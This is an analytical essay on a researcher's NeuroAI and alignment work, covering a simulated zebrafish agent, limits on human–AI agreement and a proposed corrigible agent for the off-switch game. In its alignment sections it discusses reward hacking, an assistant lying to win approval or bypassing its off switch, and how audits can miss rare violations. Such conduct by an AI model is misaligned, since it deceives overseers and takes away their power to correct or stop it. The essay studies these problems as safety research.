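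Middlebrooks objected that researchers can choose any measure: "It almost sounds like I can pass it if I want to." Nayebi conceded that someone could pick a trivial measure, but a pass would answer only a trivial question, and other scientists could dismiss it, as they already do with questions they think worthless. He said the choice has to stay open because researchers care about different features of the brain, and nobody knows in advance which ones a good model must reproduce. A complete theory of the brain would have to pass many such tests, with many measures. Following work by Thobani and colleagues, he and his co-authors also advise researchers to use the strictest method of matching units to neurons that suits their question, because a flexible method can make poor models look as good as better ones.

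This is a reasonable answer, but it means we can learn little from a pass until we know which measure and recordings the researchers used. The number of animals also matters, because a model passes when the test finds no difference, and small studies often miss differences that exist. Two monkeys, as in the Mental-Pong study, give at most two monkey-to-monkey scores and two model-to-monkey scores. A standard two-sided rank test on these four scores cannot produce a p-value below 1/3, so no model could fail that part of the test, and the result would depend entirely on comparing the averages. Nayebi and his co-authors accept that the test can be too lenient when data are scarce, but they attribute this to the datasets and recommend recording more neurons and showing more stimuli.

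### The virtual zebrafish

The laboratory applied the test to the whole brain of larval zebrafish. The larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout the brain. The recordings covered about 300,000 cells. Roughly 130,000 were neurons and a similar number were astrocytes, cells that support neurons and, in these fish, also help control behaviour.

The recordings came from experiments that Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues published in 2019. They held a fish by the head in a virtual environment where stripes drifted past, as if a current were carrying it backwards. When swimming had no effect on the view, the fish struggled, gave up for a while and then tried again. Certain neurons signal each failed attempt, and the astrocytes add up these signals. When the total is high enough, the astrocytes activate other neurons that stop the swimming. Mu and colleagues showed,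 by interfering with the astrocytes, that fish need them to give up reliably.

The fish gets no external reward for any of this, so it suited the study of intrinsic goals. Keller and colleagues built a simulated fish with six segments, five motorised joints and vision about as sharp as a real larva's. They first tried existing methods of artificial curiosity, one of which rewards an agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly. Agents trained with these methods either swam all the time or didn't move at all.

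The team's own method, 3M-Progress, has two stages. In the first, the agent swims freely in simulated currents and learns a world model of how its movements change what it senses. The researchers then freeze this model, which becomes the agent's fixed expectation of how water behaves. In the second stage they hold the agent by the head, as Mu's team held the fish, and it learns another world model of its new situation. At each moment t, the mismatch εₜ measures how far apart the two models' predictions are. The agent's reward is

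rₜ = |ε̂ₜ − εₜ|,

where ε̂ₜ is a running average of the mismatch.

When the agent tries to swim, the old model predicts that the view will change and the new one predicts that it will not, so the mismatch is large. When the agent rests, their predictions match and the mismatch is close to zero. If the agent keeps swimming, the running average catches up with the mismatch and the reward fades. If it then stops, the mismatch drops well below the average and the reward returns. After a long rest the average is low, so swimming earns a reward again. The reward therefore favours alternating between swimming and resting.

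The agent began alternating between swimming and rest, much as the fish do, within 10 million simulated steps. To compare it with the fish's brains, the team paired each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best. One fish's brain activity predicted another's almost perfectly by this method, and the agent captured nearly all of the same variation. Keller and colleagues concluded that the agent had passed the NeuroAI Turing Test on these recordings.

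One of the rival methods shows why the test includes behaviour. According to *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's (2026) account of a talk by the study's lead author, an agent driven by prediction error explained about 60% of the variation in brain activity. Judged on that score alone, it might have seemed a decent model, but it never switched between swimming and rest.

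The near-perfect match is less impressive than it sounds because the brain activity in this task is very simple. Hadi pointed out that two patterns account for almost all of it, so a network needs only a few suitable units to match most of the cells. Keller agreed and said scores would be lower in more complex animals, though he expected the same method to still score highest.

The researchers also built part of the result into the agent. They designed the reward with zebrafish in mind, and its running average does the same job as the astrocytes. They note that an agent that learns to predict this reward needs internal units that behave like the fish's failure-signalling neurons and astrocytes. The study is good evidence that this computation is enough to produce the behaviour and the accompanying activity, but weaker evidence that a general drive to explore would produce the same computation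 without such guidance.

The team trained the agent in the simulated currents, with a reward shaped so that it would rest after regaining its position. In the second stage they also penalised effort to encourage it to try being passive. The abstract of the conference version, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, correctly states that the model was not trained on data from real fish. Some public descriptions of the work overstate the result. Leo Kozachkov, who supervised the study with Nayebi, told Schrafft, in *Embodied AI*, that the model matched brain activity "without any previous training".

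Nayebi next wants to find out whether the approach works in other kinds of bodies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*. He also hopes agents with a similar drive could work as scientists, exploring large biological datasets without a fixed goal and making chance discoveries like that of penicillin more likely.

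## Work and public views on AI alignment, 2025 to 2026

### Why he took up alignment

Nayebi's laboratory hopes to build agents that keep learning and acting on their own. In April 2025 he told Middlebrooks that he also wanted to study what happens if somebody builds such agents. He thought academics could help because much alignment work consisted of broad frameworks and discussion. In slides for his January 2026 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, he again complained that current approaches have "hardly any theoretical guarantees" outside particular settings with strong assumptions.

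Nayebi instead proves theorems about ideal agents, which have unlimited computing power and never fail for trivial reasons. He told Middlebrooks that "it's actually faster to prove a theorem than to run it". He told the Future of Life Institute that it is also safer, because nobody should run such agents in the real world to see what they do. In the slides for his May 2025 talk, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, he argued that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, people should avoid it in practice, where agents malfunction or refuse to cooperate.

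In the interview with Middlebrooks, Nayebi said he was "not a doomer" and that people were more likely than any AI system, especially today's, to harm other people. He still worried that a capable agent might seem helpful for a while and later cause a catastrophe, though he did not expect this soon. Middlebrooks objected that people have usually built things first and made them safe later. Nayebi replied that earlier technology was passive, whereas an AI agent takes in information and intentionally acts on it.

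### The cost of agreement

Nayebi posted his first alignment paper in February 2025 and presented the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. In it, he treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives, such as honesty or harmlessness. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. Each agent begins with private information and a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the states before the conversation. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

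This builds on a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. If two rational agents with the same prior know each other's estimates, and know that they know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson, later Nayebi's co-author on the quantum paper, showed that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement depends on ε, δ and the number of agents, but not on the number of possible states. Until the agents agree, messages keep moving someone's estimate up or down by roughly ε, like a random walk. This cannot go on for long because the estimates have to stay between 0 and 1.

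Aaronson assumes that agents share a prior, which may not be true of people and AI systems. Nayebi therefore has his agents exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, and then follow Aaronson's procedure. The whole process takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states, so ideal agents can always agree eventually.

The lower bound gives the least they might have to exchange. For some objectives and priors, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

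M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. With 10 objectives, 5 agents and ε = 1/1024, the logarithm (to base 2) is 10 and the formula gives 10 × 25 × 10 = 2,500 bits, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. Doubling the objectives doubles the figure and doubling the agents quadruples it, but halving ε adds only 250 bits. In a forum post on his alignment work, Nayebi (2025), in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, calls the number of objectives the more basic bottleneck. People mostly need AI systems to agree with them, and care less whether the systems agree with one another.

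He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this does not follow from the formula without a further assumption. If the constant is 1, a million objectives in the same example would need 250 million bits, or about 31 megabytes, which is less than many phone apps. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows exponentially, as it would if every state of the world needed its own objective, since a hundred yes-or-no facts can describe about 10³⁰ states. Nayebi offers this as the worst case, but he does not show that human values are so fragmented.

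Nayebi also told Middlebrooks that brain-computer interfaces, which Elon Musk has promoted as a way for people to keep up with AI, would not solve alignment. Human brains are limited, and even unlimited brains linked directly to one another would have to exchange too many bits if they had too many tasks to agree on.

### Rare states and reward hacking

An AI system hacks its reward when it scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Nayebi calls this "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. In his main argument, agents with limited computing power have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents differ only over a dangerous state with probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. When ν is one in a million, 100,000 samples will miss the state about 90% of the time, and the agents will appear to agree.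 Nayebi then constructs a case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, D, so the sampling time grows as e^D.

Under the theorem, sampling leaves gaps. For reward hacking to occur, something must also lead the system into one. A system that searches hard for reward might well find a gap, but that is an assumption about its search, not part of the proof. The exponential bound also comes from a state so improbable that an ordinary system would almost never meet it by chance. Such a state matters if it would cause enormous damage or if the system has a reason to seek it out.

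In the paper, Nayebi considers two limited agents that must imitate ideal reasoners on a single objective, with very loose tolerances. He estimates the number of steps at about 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros, which is the running time he can guarantee for one particular procedure. That procedure is far too slow to use, but a faster one might exist.

His practical advice, which does not depend on such numbers, is that developers should settle on a small set of objectives and search deliberately for failures where they would do the most harm, since they cannot test everything evenly. A coding agent, for example, needs to write complete, working, documented code, which does not require settling moral philosophy first. He told Middlebrooks that a misaligned agent making a sandwich is much less of a worry than one running a nuclear power plant.

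### Do worst cases matter?

Nayebi argues that a problem that is hard for ideal agents can only be harder for real people and AI systems, which are not ideal reasoners. This is convincing for any one problem, but his bounds assume worst-case problems as well as ideal agents. They show that agreement is hard to reach for some objectives and priors, and it might be much easier for the ones people actually have. Nayebi partly accepts this, since he recommends exploiting the structure of each task. When a reader of his forum post asked in what contexts people could make D small, he agreed that his results implied a need to compress it to a few well-defined features.

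Another reader suggested that a language model might already have learned most human values from its training text, so that people would only have to point to them. Nayebi answered that the lower bound applies no matter where the system acquires the bits. The reader agreed but noted that a modern training set contains roughly 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to acquire than others. The reader's argument seems stronger, because a lower bound on the amount of information is a poor guide to difficulty when the information is already abundant.

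A more basic limitation is that Nayebi's model assumes agents report their estimates honestly and defines alignment as those estimates matching. A system could know exactly how people would score an action and still do something else. The model measures how hard it is to tell an AI system what people want, but does not address how to make the system act on it.

### An agent that accepts correction

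In his next project, Nayebi looked for a small set of values that might be worth agreeing on. He chose corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by humans. Nate Soares and colleagues had set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015: the agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, make sure any agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise do its job.

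In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first posted in July 2025, Nayebi calls his proposal "the first implementable framework for corrigibility". That claim is hard to reconcile with Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which presents a safety layer, proves that it works in a large class of non-hostile environments and reports tests of it in a simulator. In the version published after a January 2026 workshop, Nayebi narrows the claim to the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game.

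Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced that game in 2017. In the variant Nayebi uses, neither the assistant nor the human sees the full state of the world. The assistant may send messages, then chooses whether to act at once and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Nayebi gives the assistant five values, in order of priority:

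- Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
- Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: a penalty for changing a chosen set of other measures, again compared with doing nothing.
- Task reward: the ordinary usefulness of the result, which must lie between −B and B.

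The assistant adds these up after multiplying each by a weight. The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, and Nayebi requires gaps between them:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest penalty for any irreversible step. Suppose B = 1, c = 0.5 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy all three conditions. The assistant believes its action is worth +1, and that a human who hears the truth will switch it off, which is worth −1.

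| Invented example | Deference | Switch | Truth | Low impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly and accept shutdown | +10 | 0 | +6 | 0 | −1 | 15 |
| Win honest approval for a version with a small irreversible effect | +10 | 0 | +6 | −2.5 | +1 | 14.5 |
| Lie to win approval | +10 | 0 | −6 | 0 | +1 | 5 |
| Act without asking | −10 | 0 | +6 | 0 | +1 | −3 |

Accepting shutdown scores highest because the task can never add more than 2 points, and every violation loses more than that. Nayebi proves that when penalties are this large relative to the task reward, the best policy in a single round is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps. This holds even if the human is irrational.

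Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still be harmful, and that a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. To prove that people benefit on average, he has to assume that the human always switches the agent off when its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average.

He also proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down, it can replace its own reward with a larger one, and some disasters earn positive reward. His own agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum, but Nayebi replies that the gaps make the sum behave like a ranking. That is true in the one-round game, but it suggests that the agent escapes the impossibility result because of what its reward contains and the fixed limits on that reward. Keeping the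 values separate has the different advantage of making them easier to inspect.

### Errors in learning and planning

A real system would have to learn these values and would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of acting without permission, lying or taking an irreversible step is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × learning error),

where C gets smaller as the gaps between the weights get wider. In the invented example C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 16%. Larger weights do not automatically help, because they also magnify any mistake in the values they multiply.

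As Nayebi states the theorem, the learning error is the largest error over every possible history. This requirement is much stronger than a limit on the mean-squared error described in the abstract, which is a kind of average, because a network can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation. Nayebi argues in the barriers paper that nobody can cover all the rare states of a large world, so his two results fit together less well than he suggests.

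The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Nayebi discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round and requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total reward available in one round. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and that largest reward is more than four times α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. Reinforcement learning usually uses a γ above 0.9. An agent that meets the condition values rewards in the next round less than a ninth as much as rewards in the present one, and less than a hundredth as much with the invented weights above.

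The bound on failure also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. Since γ is below 1/9, the sum passes 400 million by the tenth round, so the bound is meaningful only if the errors are correspondingly tiny. In his forum post, Nayebi writes that the failure probability "degrades linearly rather than exponentially". This is right about the size of the errors, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The many-round guarantee of human benefit is weaker still, because it requires every safe history to earn at least B, the most that any history can earn, and allows no error. Such an agent would not necessarily fail, but the theorem offers little reassurance beyond a few rounds.

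A reader of the post made a different argument about short-sightedness. The reader said that an agent that strictly ranks its goals will spend all its effort making the top one slightly more certain and never get to the rest, unless it looks only a short way ahead. Nayebi replied that the four safety values apply only to the present step, while the task reward also covers later ones. An agent fully satisfies deference as soon as it waits, he said, so it gains nothing by pursuing deference further. The reader agreed that the formalism does what it should, but said the challenge was to get an actual AI system to be short-sighted in the right way.

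### From theorem to trained system

That challenge is probably the most serious one for the whole proposal. The theorems describe an agent that maximises the five values, more or less accurately. Developers train a neural network by rewarding behaviour and hoping that it generalises as intended, rather than by writing values into it. In the 2025 version of his paper, Nayebi calls the remaining problem "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". This understates the difficulty, since whether a system has learned the intended goal or something that merely resembles it in training is a central problem of alignment. Nayebi is more guarded in the workshop version, where he says that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models and that the next step is to find out how to learn the values in practice.

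The list of values may also be longer than it looks. A third reader wanted "don't kill all the humans" in the core. Nayebi said it could go under low impact, as another measure the agent must not change. But the penalty is an average over all the measures, so each addition reduces the weight of the others. With a hundred measures, completely changing one adds 0.01 to the penalty, and α₄ would have to be more than 200 times Bα₅. Somebody also has to choose the measures, which reintroduces some of the disagreement about values that corrigibility was supposed to avoid. The provably safe agent also asks permission before every action, which would heavily burden the human if the agent takes thousands of steps a day.

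Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. He proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which also appears in his undergraduate paper on hypercomputers, because one could build an agent that runs any given program and breaks the rules only if that program stops. Nayebi acknowledges in his forum post that this result may be folklore. The result does not rule out proving that a particular, carefully designed agent is safe.

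He argues that an auditor can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps without seeing its private workings, and he recommends repeating short audits. However, he defines safe as having exactly zero probability of a violation within those steps. An auditor who samples runs can show that violations are uncommon but will usually miss one that happens once in a billion runs.

### Basic income, capable agents and consciousness

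In 2025 Nayebi also published an economic model of how productive AI would have to be for its profits to pay for a universal basic income. He found that AI would need to be far less capable if the public owned about a third of those profits, a share he calls Scandinavian. In the forum post he adds that the cost of alignment affects whether such an income is feasible.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi returns to what goes on inside an agent and asks what it must contain to perform well on many tasks. Jonathan Richens and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a sufficiently competent agent must have a world model. They assumed that the agent sees everything relevant, never chooses at random and does well on every goal. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, allows random choices and extends the argument to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

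His proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose an agent must bet on whether pressing a lever n times will open a door at most k times or more than k times. If the better bet wins with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1, an agent whose success rate is within 10% of the best possible can choose the worse bet only about 11% of the time. By varying k and watching the bets, an observer can estimate how often the agent expects the door to open, and the estimate improves as n grows. An agent that sees only part of its environment must also remember whatever parts of its history affect the bets. This supports including a world model in Nayebi's five-module agent, although the theorem applies only to the features of the world that the tasks test.

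Nayebi's 2026 post of the same title goes much further. He used to think that intelligence and consciousness were independent, but now suspects that consciousness comes with capability. He argues that an agent that predicts the results of its own actions needs a model of itself, and that an agent that manages different kinds of tasks needs lasting internal variables that resemble simple emotions. He states that it is unproven that these structures lead to subjective experience.

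One reader thought the results were impressive but concerned computation rather than consciousness. Nayebi answered that brains are physical and that all finite physical processes are computations, citing his old paper on hypercomputers. Even if he is right, that does not establish which computations are conscious. A chess program predicts the consequences of its own moves, and few people would call it conscious for that reason. Hadfield-Menell raised a related doubt, that the way the components are connected might matter. Nayebi thinks this is unlikely, because human brains differ in their wiring and are all conscious, but he does not rule it out.
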